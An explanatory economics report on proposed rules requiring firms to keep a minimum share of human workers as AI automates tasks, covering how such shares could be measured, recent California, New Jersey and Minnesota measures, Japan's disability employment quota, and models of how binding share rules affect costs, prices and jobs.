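# Requiring firms to keep a minimum share of human workers: the economic consequences

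## What the rules would require, and which ones exist

A minimum human share rule legally requires that people, rather than machines or AI systems, do at least a stated fraction of a firm's work. Other measures meant to keep people employed as machines take over more tasks include taxes on automation, requirements to give notice of layoffs, and laws that reserve particular jobs for people. As of December 2026, no country or US state appears to have enacted a general minimum human share rule, though several have narrower measures in force.

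Hiring quotas, which require that a minimum share of a firm's employees come from a named group, are much more common than human share rules. Saudi Arabia sets hiring quotas for its own citizens. A human share rule is harder to apply because the government has to measure how work is divided between people and machines, rather than count people.

### One office, six ways to count

A hypothetical insurance office employs 60 people to process claims. Each costs $60,000 a year and works 1,500 hours, so an hour of labour costs $40. The office handles 90,000 claims a year, and each takes an hour, half spent on paperwork and half on talking to the claimant and deciding what to pay. The office then buys an AI system that does the paperwork for $4 a claim, compared with $20 for a person. Thirty people can do the remaining work. Suppose the law requires people to do at least 60 percent of the work.

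| What the law counts | How the count goes | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount, current staff | 30 people; software is not a head | 100% |
| Headcount against the level before automation | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Hours as logged | 45,000 staff hours; 1,500 computing hours at a minute a claim | 97% |
| Hours a person would have needed | 45,000 of 90,000 | 50% |
| Payroll as a share of spending on staff and AI | $1.8 million of $2.16 million | 83% |
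| Tasks | One of the two tasks in each claim | 50% |

The same office passes on three of these counts and fails on the other three. A payroll share becomes easier to meet as AI gets cheaper. If the supplier cuts its price to $1 a claim, the human share rises from 83 to 95 percent, though nobody's work has changed. A comparison with past headcount is easy to audit, but a firm that shrinks because it lost customers fails it, and a new firm has no past headcount to compare. A task count comes closest to what supporters of such a rule care about, but the result depends on how tasks are divided. If the paperwork is split into reading, checking and data entry, people do one task in four.

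Someone must also decide what counts as a person doing a task. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) sorts the "human-in-the-loop" provisions in US laws, which require a person somewhere in an automated process. Their wording ranges from "involvement" to "meaningful review", and under the weakest laws even a cursory look can let a firm avoid their requirements. If the law counts a claims handler who clicks "approve" on a finished file as having done the work, the office could meet almost any threshold with a handful of staff.

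The drafter must also choose whether the rule applies to each site, each firm or a whole industry. If the claims office belongs to an insurer with 200 other staff whose work is not automated, the firm as a whole reaches 88 percent, measured by the hours a person would have needed, and passes easily. The office would fail a rule applied to each site, but so would a warehouse designed to run with almost no staff, even if its owner employs thousands elsewhere. An industry-wide share makes no single firm responsible, so it would need some way to divide the duty, such as allowances that firms could trade.

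Most employment laws exempt small firms. Recent AI measures set different thresholds, so whether the claims office is covered depends on the measure. California's layoff-notice law covers establishments of 75 or more people, a New Jersey bill covers employers of 100 or more, and a Minnesota bill starts at the equivalent of 50 full-time employees. Only the Minnesota bill would cover an independent office of 60 people. A firm that starts out with AI and 20 staff might never reach any of these thresholds, so a rule with a size threshold would weigh most on firms that already employ many people.

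To reach 60 percent on the task count, the office would need 36 people instead of 30. Each worker it does without saves it $48,000 a year ($60,000 in pay, less $12,000 for the AI system to do the same paperwork). If the yearly fine for each missing worker were below $48,000, paying it would be cheaper than complying, and the rule would work as a tax. Fines in current measures are far smaller, from $500 per violation in one California law to a maximum of $10,000 for each willful violation in the Minnesota bill. Those fines enforce notices and reviews, which cost employers little, so a share rule would need much larger penalties.

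### Reserving jobs and decisions for people

A staffing mandate requires a person for a given machine, vehicle, site or decision, whatever the firm's overall share of human workers. California enacted two such mandates in the summer of 2026. Under SB 928, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 27 August, the instructor of record for a California State University course must be a person who meets the university's rule for faculty. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) extends the requirement to librarians, counsellors and coaches, and expressly allows staff to use AI tools. AB 2148, signed on 30 June, defines public school employees and contractors working in public schools as natural persons, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026).

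Earlier drafts of the school law, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), would have protected teachers who refused to use educational technology and barred schools from deploying any that staff could not switch off. Legislators cut those parts, and the rest passed both houses with no votes against. The Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, in *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, presented the university law as a protection for faculty jobs. But the statute does not limit how many courses or students one instructor may cover with AI help, so the university could obey it and still employ far fewer teachers.

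Bans on AI-only decisions protect the people those decisions affect, and create human work only as a by-product. The clearest recent case is California's SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the output, discard the output if that person finds it wrong or cannot corroborate it, and tell the employee in writing that a system was involved. Under the statute, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), unions can waive these requirements in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions, and the reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. In Khan's August account of the bill, the reviewer would compile independent evidence, which would have taken more human time.

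The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. Merchant's sympathetic account, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), lists two other bills that he vetoed this time. One would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, and the other would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before bringing in AI that affects their members.

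### Notice, and the trouble with asking why a job went

Layoff notice laws let employers automate and regulate only the notice they must give. SB 951, the other employment law in California's September package, adds to an existing duty to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures. When AI or other automation has caused such a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must now state how many jobs were lost for that reason, which functions the employer will automate and what type of system will do them. The state must publish summaries every quarter. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the first version of the bill would have required 90 days' notice for the loss of 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), keeps the old trigger of 50 layoffs within 30 days. It sets no start date. California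 laws usually take effect on the following 1 January, though press reports give July 2027.

SB 951 does not require notice from an employer who stops replacing people as they leave. The legislature evidently saw this gap, because the law also orders a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028, which may recommend requiring notice from employers who permanently stop hiring for a job because of AI.

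New York's experience suggests that such notices will reveal little. Since 2025 the state has asked employers to disclose whether AI was behind a layoff, but no notice has cited it, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Across the US, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 percent of the total, according to figures Giella quotes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs* suggests that New York employers have most likely given other reasons. A share rule would avoid this problem because enforcing it means counting who does the work, without having to establish why a job disappeared.

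Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026), a proposed law, would require employers to give 90 days' notice before automation displaces ten employees or ten percent of a department, whichever is less. For those 90 days, the employer would have to keep the affected people on, or pay them equivalent wages, and fund approved retraining. Violators would owe back pay and lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. The claims office would spend about $444,000 on 90 days' pay for its 30 surplus staff but would save $1.44 million a year, so the bill would delay the automation without making it unprofitable.

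The Minnesota bill's prospects look poor. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss* reports that a House committee heard the companion bill and took no action. The Senate version last moved on 7 April 2026, according to the Minnesota Legislature, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the 2025–2026 legislature ends.

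New Jersey has several bills on AI in the workplace. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026), introduced in June, would require employers to notify the state's labour department 90 days before bringing in an AI system that they expect to eliminate or restructure 25 or more positions. Employers that gave late notice would pay $500 to $3,000 per affected employee. The bill would also add 26 weeks of unemployment benefits for people displaced by AI. Its findings reject slowing innovation on the ground that this would make the state less competitive. Union backers of a separate bill from May, the FAIR Act, describe it in FAIR Act NJ's *AI is changing the workplace* (2026). It would require humans to be responsible for hiring and firing, and would give public workers a say and retraining when AI threatens their jobs.

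### Taxes and credits

An automation tax charges firms for each unit of automated work and lets them decide how many people to keep. A robot tax applies to machines, while a token tax, which some recent bills propose, applies to AI usage. Mississippi's HB 1810 proposed a cruder version, a tax of up to $10,000 on each position displaced by AI at employers of more than 50 people. Neither that bill nor a New York bill to tax employers who displace workers with AI made much progress in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Another New York proposal began as a direct tax on firms that replaced workers with AI, but the National Law Review reports that the version the legislature passed requires firms to file annual reports instead.

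Legislators have been more willing to subsidize firms for employing people than to charge them for using machines. The New Jersey transition bill includes a credit of up to $750,000 for employers who maintain their headcount while deploying AI. This is the closest any of these bills comes to a minimum human share rule, but it is voluntary and compares a firm with its own past headcount. California has already enacted a narrow subsidy of this type through its Community NEWS Act, which gives local news outlets a tax credit of $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. An outlet that replaces a reporter with software loses the credit.

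### The missing general rule

English-language surveys of the field report no law that sets the human share of a firm's work. Khan's essay covers laws that require human review, let workers override a system, or forbid AI from performing named tasks such as nursing assessments, but none of these laws sets a percentage. TechTarget's survey also covers countries outside the US. The strongest protection it reports is a ruling by an appellate court in Hangzhou, China, that adopting AI does not count as an uncontrollable circumstance that justifies layoffs. The ruling protects current employees but does not require employers to replace those who leave, so a firm's human share could still fall year by year.

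In October 2025 the consultancy Gartner forecast that "certified human quotas" would exist in 30 percent or more of the leading economies by 2032. ASE's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* describes these as a set percentage of human involvement in automated work. HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas* quotes a Gartner vice president who expects legislation to bring them in more than company strategy, and who says firms may have to prove that they comply. Neither account gives a basis for the 30 percent figure. It is also unclear what would fulfil the forecast, because HRreview's main example of the trend is the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and that law sets no share. Much of the prediction has already come true if such oversight counts as a quota, but no government has started to require a minimum percentage.

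### How economists model the choice

Because no general rule exists, most of the argument about the effects of one relies on economic models. The usual one is the task-based model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It treats production as a set of tasks and assumes that a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In the claims office, the AI system gets the paperwork because it costs $4, against $20 for a person, and people keep the conversations as long as they do them better or more cheaply.

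Automation then affects employment in two opposite ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. In the claims office, the same 90,000 claims now need 30 people instead of 60. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and prices, which increases output. A claim used to cost $40 to process and now costs $24. If the office passes the saving on to customers and its volume grows by half, it needs 45 people, and if its volume doubles, it needs 60 again. Customers who pay less can also spend more elsewhere, which supports jobs in other firms, though often for different people in different places. If the office keeps the saving as profit, its prices don't change and it still employs 30 people.

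The size of the saving matters. An AI system that did the paperwork for $19 a claim would displace the same 30 people but lower the cost of a claim by only a dollar, so there would be almost no productivity effect to offset the displacement. The model also assumes that some tasks are left for people. If AI could handle the conversations too, and at a lower cost, the office would need nobody to process claims however much its business grew.

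A binding minimum human share limits both effects, keeping people on the paperwork and the price of a claim higher than it would otherwise be. People take four broad positions on whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Some would require firms to keep people because they think firms left alone will automate more than is best for firms and workers together. Others would tax machines and let each firm choose its own mix. Many critics of both approaches would let firms automate freely while governments compensate and retrain the workers who lose out, which is roughly the reasoning in the New Jersey bill's findings. A fourth group, concerned about the safety of advanced AI, would slow adoption to give safety research more time. A share rule restricts deployment (the use of AI in the economy) and affects development (the building of more capable systems) only indirectly, so this group also has to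 show that slower deployment would slow development.

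## What a binding share rule does inside a firm

A minimum human share changes what a firm does only if it requires more human work than the firm would choose anyway. Economists call such a rule binding. A care home where people do 90 percent of the work can ignore a 40 percent rule, but a software company that has automated most of its customer support cannot. The example below follows a firm like the software company, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any published study.

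### The cost of each unit

Suppose each unit the firm sells takes one hour of human work, and AI could do any part of that work equally well. An hour of human work costs w. The AI that replaces it costs c, which is less than w. With no rule, the firm uses only AI. If the law requires people to do a share s of the work, the firm uses exactly that share, because each further hour it gave to a person would add w − c to its costs. Its cost per unit is

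sw + (1 − s)c

Suppose a unit of output costs $30 if people do all the work (w) and $6 if AI does it all (c), and the rule requires people to do at least 40 percent of the work (s). The firm then spends $12 on people and $3.60 on AI per unit, or $15.60 in total, compared with $6 without the rule.

If the price of AI then falls from $6 to $1, the firm's cost falls only to $12.60, because $12 of it is wages. The cost for a competitor not covered by the rule would fall to $1. A fixed share therefore puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as AI gets cheaper, even though the firm's own costs also fall.

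The example measures the human share of the work by the hours a person would have needed to do it. If the law instead required people's pay to be 40 percent of the firm's spending on staff and AI, people would need to do only about 12 percent of the work, and a unit would cost $8.82.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reaches the same result in a more detailed model. The firm has layers of managers above a layer of line workers, and it can divide any task between people and AI agents. The cost of a person rises with skill and with the number of management layers. The cost of an AI agent includes its running costs and its training, spread over all the places that use it. Both also include a cost for risk, which covers errors, absence and turnover for people, and unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the firm's reputation for AI.

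With no constraint, the firm gives the whole task to whichever person or AI agent costs least after accounting for risk. Banerjee and colleagues then add a minimum human fraction. If at least one AI agent costs less than every person, the firm minimizes its cost by giving people exactly that minimum.

A share rule is most expensive where AI is most reliable. If the firm in the example expected AI errors to cost it $10 an hour, AI would cost $16 an hour in all. The rule would still bind, but each hour of human work would add $14 to costs instead of $24. If the firm expected errors to cost $25 an hour, people would be cheaper and it would employ them without any rule. Banerjee and colleagues take the amount of work as given, so their model can't be used to estimate how many jobs a rule preserves once higher prices drive customers away.

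### A hidden charge on AI and a hidden subsidy for people

A firm under a share rule behaves as though it paid a charge on AI and received a subsidy for human work. Write h for its hours of human work and a for the hours of work it gives to AI. The rule requires h to be at least s(h + a), which rearranges to

(1 − s)h ≥ sa

Each hour of AI work uses up s units of the firm's slack under the rule, and each hour of human work adds 1 − s. One unit of slack lets the firm move one hour of work from a person to AI, which saves it w − c. The rule therefore acts like a charge of s(w − c) on each hour of AI work and a subsidy of (1 − s)(w − c) on each hour of human work.

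In the example, a $9.60 charge raises the effective cost of an hour of AI work from $6 to $15.60, and a $14.40 subsidy lowers the effective cost of an hour of human work from $30 to the same $15.60. Over 100 hours of work, the charge on 60 AI hours and the subsidy on 40 human hours each total $576, so they cancel inside the firm and no money passes through the state. Customers pay for the arrangement through higher prices. The charge alone would save no jobs here, because AI at $15.60 would still be cheaper than a person at $30.

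Environmental regulators have used the same kind of rule. A low carbon fuel standard, such as the one California launched in 2007, limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy across the fuels a producer sells. Holland, Hughes and Knittel showed in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (2008) that such a standard acts as a tax on fuels dirtier than the limit and a subsidy on cleaner ones. They add that their analysis applies to any policy that regulates a rate when its target is a level.

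Because the rule sets a ratio rather than a number of jobs, a firm can comply without hiring anyone. Suppose a firm uses 30 hours of human work and 70 hours of AI work, and must reach a 40 percent human share. It can move ten hours from AI to people, or it can cut its AI work to 45 hours, sell a quarter less and hire nobody. Holland and colleagues found that fuel producers under a similar rule would do some of both, cutting dirty fuel and expanding clean fuel. They also cite South African schools, where the pass rate in school-leaving exams rose after 1997 while the number of passes fell slightly. Researchers attributed this partly to how schools responded to political pressure over their pass rates.

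The effects of a human share rule would also depend on the baseline it uses. In their simulation of a national fuel standard that cut carbon intensity by 10 percent, Holland and colleagues put the average cost of avoiding a ton of emissions at $307 to $2,272. A version that measured emissions against past energy production achieved the same cut for $60 to $868 a ton. Those figures do not carry over to labour, but a similar change of baseline would remove the share rule's hidden charge on AI. If the law fixed the number of people a firm must keep, based on its past headcount, the firm could meet each extra order with AI at $6, and the wages of its protected staff would become a fixed cost. Prices could fall further than under a share rule, provided the firm still earned enough to pay those wages. New competitors would not have to pay them, because they have no past headcount.

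### How many jobs the rule leaves

A higher share means more human work in each unit sold, but it also raises the price, so the firm sells fewer units. The balance depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Call it e and suppose it is the same at every price. Suppose also that the price equals the unit cost. (A fixed percentage profit margin would give the same results.) The starting point is a firm with 100 jobs, where people do everything and the price is $30. Its jobs at any other share are then

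100 × s × (30 / price)^e

| Human share | Price | Jobs if e = 0.5 | Jobs if e = 1 | Jobs if e = 2 | Jobs if e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | $8.40 | 19 | 36 | 128 | 456 |
| 25% | $12.00 | 40 | 63 | 156 | 391 |
| 40% | $15.60 | 55 | 77 | 148 | 284 |
| 60% | $20.40 | 73 | 88 | 130 | 191 |
| 80% | $25.20 | 87 | 95 | 113 | 135 |
| 100% | $30.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

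When e is 1 or less, customers are not very sensitive to price, and jobs rise with the share all the way to 100 percent. When e is above 1, jobs rise at first and then fall. They peak at

s = c / ((e − 1)(w − c))

or at 100 percent if the formula gives a number above 1. With these costs, that happens whenever e is below 1.25. With e at 2, the peak is at 6/24, or 25 percent. The price is then $12, the firm sells 625 units, and people do a quarter of the work, which makes about 156 jobs.

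Total human work peaks at a 25 percent share because the extra cost of using people is then half the price. Of the $12 price, $6 is what AI would have cost for the whole job, and the other $6 is the extra cost of using people. Raising the share by one percent (from 25 to 25.25) puts one percent more human work in each unit, but it also raises the extra cost by one percent and so the price by half a percent. With e at 2, sales then fall by one percent, which cancels the gain. Above 25 percent, the extra cost is more than half the price, so raising the share loses more work through lower sales than it adds per unit. Below 25 percent, the reverse holds.

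With e at 2, any share between about 6 and 100 percent leaves the firm with more than the 100 jobs it had before AI, because the lower price brings in so many customers. But the rule also reduces output. Without it, the firm would sell 2,500 units and employ nobody. At the job-maximizing share, it sells 625.

The job-maximizing share falls as AI gets cheaper. If c falls from $6 to $3, that share drops from 25 to about 11 percent, and the number of jobs it produces rises to 278. A law that kept the share at 25 percent would leave 237 jobs. A legislature that wanted the most jobs would have to keep lowering the share, which supporters of the rule might find hard to accept.

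These figures assume constant elasticity, which becomes doubtful over such large price changes. For example, people would not file 25 times as many insurance claims because claims had become cheaper to process. If demand levels off as the price falls, the job-maximizing share is higher than the formula gives. The example also holds wages fixed, although a firm that grew from 100 to 456 jobs would probably have to pay more to fill them. If the firm kept its savings as profit instead of cutting its price, sales would not change and every increase in the share would add jobs.

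Elasticity also depends on which firms the rule covers. If it covers a whole industry, customers can respond only by buying less, and e may be low. If it covers one firm in ten, customers can switch to the other nine, and e for the covered firms is high. Exempt small firms and foreign competitors also raise e by giving customers somewhere else to buy.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. It contains no share rule. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a person when an AI system would save enough to cover the cost of firing. In this model too, the outcome depends on demand elasticity, with AI adding 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when elasticity is low and almost nothing when it is high. A wider gap between the price of AI and human wages reduces displacement, because cheap AI lets firms expand.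 A share rule would work against that expansion. It could help most where elasticity is low, because firms there do not make up for lost jobs by growing.

### When tasks differ

The example treats every hour of work as equally easy to automate. In most firms, AI is far cheaper than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a moderate rule costs much less. Suppose a person still costs $30 an hour for any task, but the cost of AI rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $60 for the hardest. The firm gives AI the half of the work it does more cheaply, and a unit costs $22.50. If the law requires a 60 percent human share, the firm reassigns to people the tasks where AI was only slightly cheaper.

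| Required human share | Cost per unit | Extra cost compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | $22.50 | none |
| 60% | $22.80 | $0.30 |
| 70% | $23.70 | $1.20 |
| 80% | $25.20 | $2.70 |
| 90% | $27.30 | $4.80 |
| 100% | $30.00 | $7.50 |

The first ten points of human share cost 30 cents and the last ten cost $2.70. Because the first points cost so little, a rule set just above the firm's own choice adds jobs whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, jobs peak at 114 when the share is about 77 percent, compared with 89 under no rule and 100 if people did every task. The earlier example peaked at 25 percent because all the tasks in it were alike. The job-maximizing share depends on details of each firm's work that a legislature cannot see.

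Trade economists have studied a rule of this form in more depth. To sell cars within North America without paying tariffs, a carmaker must get a minimum share of each car's content from the region. The 2020 trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada raised that share from 62.5 to 75 percent. In the model in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2022), a firm that complies buys increasingly expensive regional parts until it reaches the minimum. It makes the same choices as it would if the government taxed its foreign parts and gave the money back. Its costs barely rise at first and then climb more and more steeply, as in the table.

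As the rule gets stricter, regional content also rises and then falls. (The Laffer curve in the title is the idea that tax revenue does the same as the tax rate goes up.) A firm can always refuse to comply and pay the tariff, and it then has no reason to buy more regional parts than it would have bought without the rule. A stricter rule leads more firms to do this, so regional content eventually falls.

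Tightening a share rule can reduce a firm's human work if the penalty is the same however far the firm falls short. Suppose the firm in the table loses a tax break worth $2 per unit if it misses the required share. Meeting a 70 percent rule costs it $1.20 per unit, so it complies. Meeting an 80 percent rule would cost $2.70, so it gives up the tax break and goes back to a 50 percent share. A fine for each missing hour avoids this. Under the 80 percent rule, a firm facing a fine of $12 an hour would move tasks to people until the next one cost more than $12 extra per hour of human work, which happens at 70 percent. It would then pay the fine on the remaining hours rather than go back to 50 percent.

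The employment estimates for the car rule changed between versions of the research. The 2022 draft estimated a 1.2 percent gain in North American employment, but a loss under the 85 percent share the US first proposed. In the published version, *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (2024), the 75 percent rule already reduces employment. With factories fixed in place, car jobs fall in all three countries. If carmakers can also move assembly, employment in both cars and trucks falls by half a percent. *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements* (2023), an intermediate version, reports that the rules make people worse off overall even before regional content peaks. The percentages do not carry over to a human share rule, which protects people against software rather than one set of factories against another. The finding that a rule somewhat stricter than firms' own choices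 can backfire does carry over. The change from a gain to a loss between versions also suggests that economists are unlikely to locate the peak precisely in advance.

### When people and AI work better together

A firm may also keep people because the last part of a task is much harder to automate than the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how the cost of an AI system rises with its accuracy. Good accuracy was fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost many times more, so it was often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and people do the rest. They applied this to 420 tasks that involve interpreting images, using a survey of 3,778 experts to establish how accurate each task needs to be. They estimated that when each firm builds its own system, only about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay, is worth automating,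 and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

On those figures, many firms would satisfy a share rule without trying. But the result depends on each firm paying for its own system. Li and colleagues found that when one AI service can be sold to everyone with the same task, firms that adopt it typically automate all but a small part of the task. Most firms now buy AI this way, so a rule that required people to do 40 percent of each automated task would probably bind.

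People and AI may also end up in different firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms choose their mix of people and machines. Under some conditions in the model, no mixed firms survive and people work only in firms without machines. A rule applied to each firm would then not affect the firms that employ people, but it would force the machine-only firms to hire people where they add least. An industry-wide minimum share might require no change.

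### Complying on paper

The discussion so far covers a firm that complies by having people do real work. Firms can also comply in cheaper ways, and which ones are available depends on what the law counts toward the share.

A firm can hire people and give them nothing useful to do. In the first example, an idle person costs the firm $30 an hour, while a person doing real work costs $24 net because the firm saves $6 on AI. The firm therefore gains only $6 an hour by giving its staff real work. If it can fill an idle post for $15 an hour, it saves $9 an hour compared with the person doing real work. Cheaper AI makes these nominal jobs more likely. If the cost of AI falls from $6 to 50 cents, even a firm that pays everyone $30 gains only 50 cents an hour by giving a person something to do, which may not cover the cost of supervision.

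Japan's quota for disabled workers shows how hiring to meet a quota can develop into an industry. According to Hosei University's *The "Disability Employment Business" that Challenges the Nature of Employment*, the required share of staff rose from 2.2 percent in 2018 to 2.7 percent in July 2026. Vendors now offer both the workplace and the work. The Japan Times (2023) reported that about 800 companies were renting farms from such agencies for around 5,000 disabled workers. Most of the companies had nothing to do with agriculture, and they often gave the produce to their own staff instead of selling it. *Why Do Companies Choose "Employment Support Businesses"?* (Kobayashi 2026) describes a May 2026 Yomiuri Shimbun report that large companies and others had hired disabled people through brokers to work from home and given them no work. Saudi Arabia's quotas for its own citizens have produced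 similar hires, known as "ghost" workers.

These arrangements account for a minority of the jobs. Japanese companies employed 704,610 disabled people in 2025, a record for the 22nd year in a row, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Firms Face Need to Improve Jobs for Disabled Workers* (2026). But only 46 percent of companies met the quota, so many chose to fall short rather than buy nominal compliance. A general human share rule could cover far more than 2.7 percent of a firm's work, and firms would then gain much more by avoiding it.

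The government has moved to regulate the vendors as well as the employers. A labour ministry official objected that disabled workers' workplaces and duties are cut off from those of other employees, according to Kobayashi's later article, *Labour Ministry Considers Law Change and Guidelines* (2026). A draft the ministry presented in November would require vendors to register, allow their registration to be revoked for improper practices, and require the companies that use them to file reports, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Registration System for "Disability Employment Business" Operators* (2026).

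Firms can also meet the share with the lowest-paid workers they can find. If the law counts heads, a cleaner who works ten hours a week counts as much as an engineer who works forty, so a firm can automate its engineers' work and hire cleaners. If it counts hours, low-paid workers are still the cheapest way to comply. Replacing $30 workers with $15 workers cuts the unit cost at a 40 percent share from $15.60 to $9.60. If it counts payroll, low pay no longer gives an advantage, but an owner can raise the human share by taking profits as salary, without changing who does the work. A task count is the hardest to satisfy with low-paid workers, because they must do the tasks, or at least appear to.

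Splitting or merging companies can change their measured share of human work without changing who does the work. If the law exempts small firms, an employer can put its automated work in a separate company with a handful of staff. If the law applies to each firm as a whole, an employer can merge instead. A software company where people do 10 percent of the work could buy a cleaning contractor of the same size where they do 90 percent, and the combined firm would reach 50 percent. If firms could trade human share credits, the contractor could sell its surplus to the software company, and neither would hire anyone.

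Japan has allowed a version of this by law since 1976. A parent company can set up a special subsidiary whose disabled staff count towards the parent's quota. According to Hosei University, the conditions include control by the parent, at least five new disabled employees, and a workforce that is more than 20 percent disabled. Some of these subsidiaries have traditionally done minor work. The one at Aflac's Japanese insurer put documents into envelopes, but Adnkronos reports that it now also designs novelty goods.

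The limited evidence on size thresholds is more reassuring. Austria requires one disabled employee for every 25 others and taxes firms that fall short. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, found that firms right at the threshold employed about 20 percent more disabled workers than firms just below it. They thought it unlikely that firms staying small to avoid the rule explained the difference. But the Austrian rule covers only one job in 26. A 40 percent human share rule would cover far more of the payroll, so firms would have much more to gain by staying below its threshold.

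The easiest option may be to buy finished work from an AI vendor. Suppose the firm in the first example stops processing orders itself and pays a vendor $7 for each completed order. The only work left inside the firm is managing the contract, which people do, so its human share is 100 percent. The vendor has few employees and may fall below the size threshold. The firm's cost per order drops from $15.60 to a little over $7.

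Using AI is hard to distinguish from buying a service. The claims office already paid its AI supplier by the claim, and a new contract could describe the same software as an outside claims service. *Displacement Is Endogenous* treats hiring an AI worker and buying AI software as the same event, in which the firm fills a position at a certain cost per period. A law would have to do the same, or firms would choose whichever label avoided the rule.

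To close the gap, the law could count the human work in everything a firm buys, as the car rules count regional content in parts. Each supplier would then have to report its human share, and so would its own suppliers. Such tracing is costly. Head and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the earlier North American content rules cost Mexican firms the equivalent of a 6 percent tariff on the goods affected. For many exporters, this cancelled the benefit of tariff-free trade. Human work would also be harder to verify, because a customs officer can check where a car part was made, whereas the vendor may hold the only record of whether a person wrote a report or settled a claim.

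## The case for requiring firms to keep people

Because a binding share rule raises a firm's costs, supporters need to show that firms would otherwise replace too many people, or that jobs are worth protecting for reasons other than output. Unions and sympathetic legislators usually start by arguing that it is unfair for employers to decide when to automate and keep the savings while workers bear the losses. Giella quotes Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, who welcomed the state's September 2026 laws as the beginning of guardrails to "ensure human control over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first". The Republican senator Josh Hawley has cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years. He and the Democrat Mark Warner have a bill that would require employers to report AI-related layoffs.

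Economists have made the stronger arguments for a minimum share, though few of them recommend one. They point to losses that an automating firm causes but does not bear, such as lower sales at other firms and skills that young workers never acquire.

### How layoffs cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces people with AI saves their wages, but those people then spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms. The firm therefore keeps the whole saving and bears only a small part of the lost sales. Economists call the loss to other firms an externality.

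Their model has an industry of N identical firms, each with the same number of tasks. A person does a task for a wage w, and AI does it for c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate, up to k for the last one. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers replace part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. For each task that a firm automates, the industry loses sales of

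d = (share of income spent in the industry) × (1 − share of lost income replaced) × w

The firms charge the same price and divide the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates loses d/N and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the cost of integrating the next task equals the wage saving minus its own share of the lost sales. The fraction of tasks it automates is

equilibrium rate = (w − c − d/N) / k

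If the firms could agree on a common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

cooperative rate = (w − c − d) / k

Firms acting separately therefore automate too much, by

gap = d(1 − 1/N) / k

The gap is zero for a monopolist, which bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of firms. The equilibrium rate is the same whatever rivals do, so each firm gains by automating up to it even if the others hold back. Foreseeing the loss therefore does not stop firms from automating that much, and neither does a promise to hold back, because every firm would profit by breaking it.

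In an example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30 percent of the wage, that workers spend half their income in the industry, and that displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost income. If the wage is $100 a task, automating a task saves a firm $70 and costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35, in sales. In an industry with very many firms, each firm bears almost none of that loss, so it automates until the next task would cost $70 to integrate. Cooperating firms would subtract the lost sales from the saving and stop when the next task would cost $35 to integrate. Competing firms therefore automate at twice the rate of cooperating firms.

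The table applies these figures to an industry where the last task costs $100 to integrate. Profit is the gain compared with no automation, and workers' income includes what displaced workers recover. Both are averages over all tasks.

| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Extra profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all cooperating | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
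| Two | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| Seven | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

In the last row, lost sales and integration costs equal the wage saving, so the owners are no better off than before AI. Workers have about a third less income than under cooperation.

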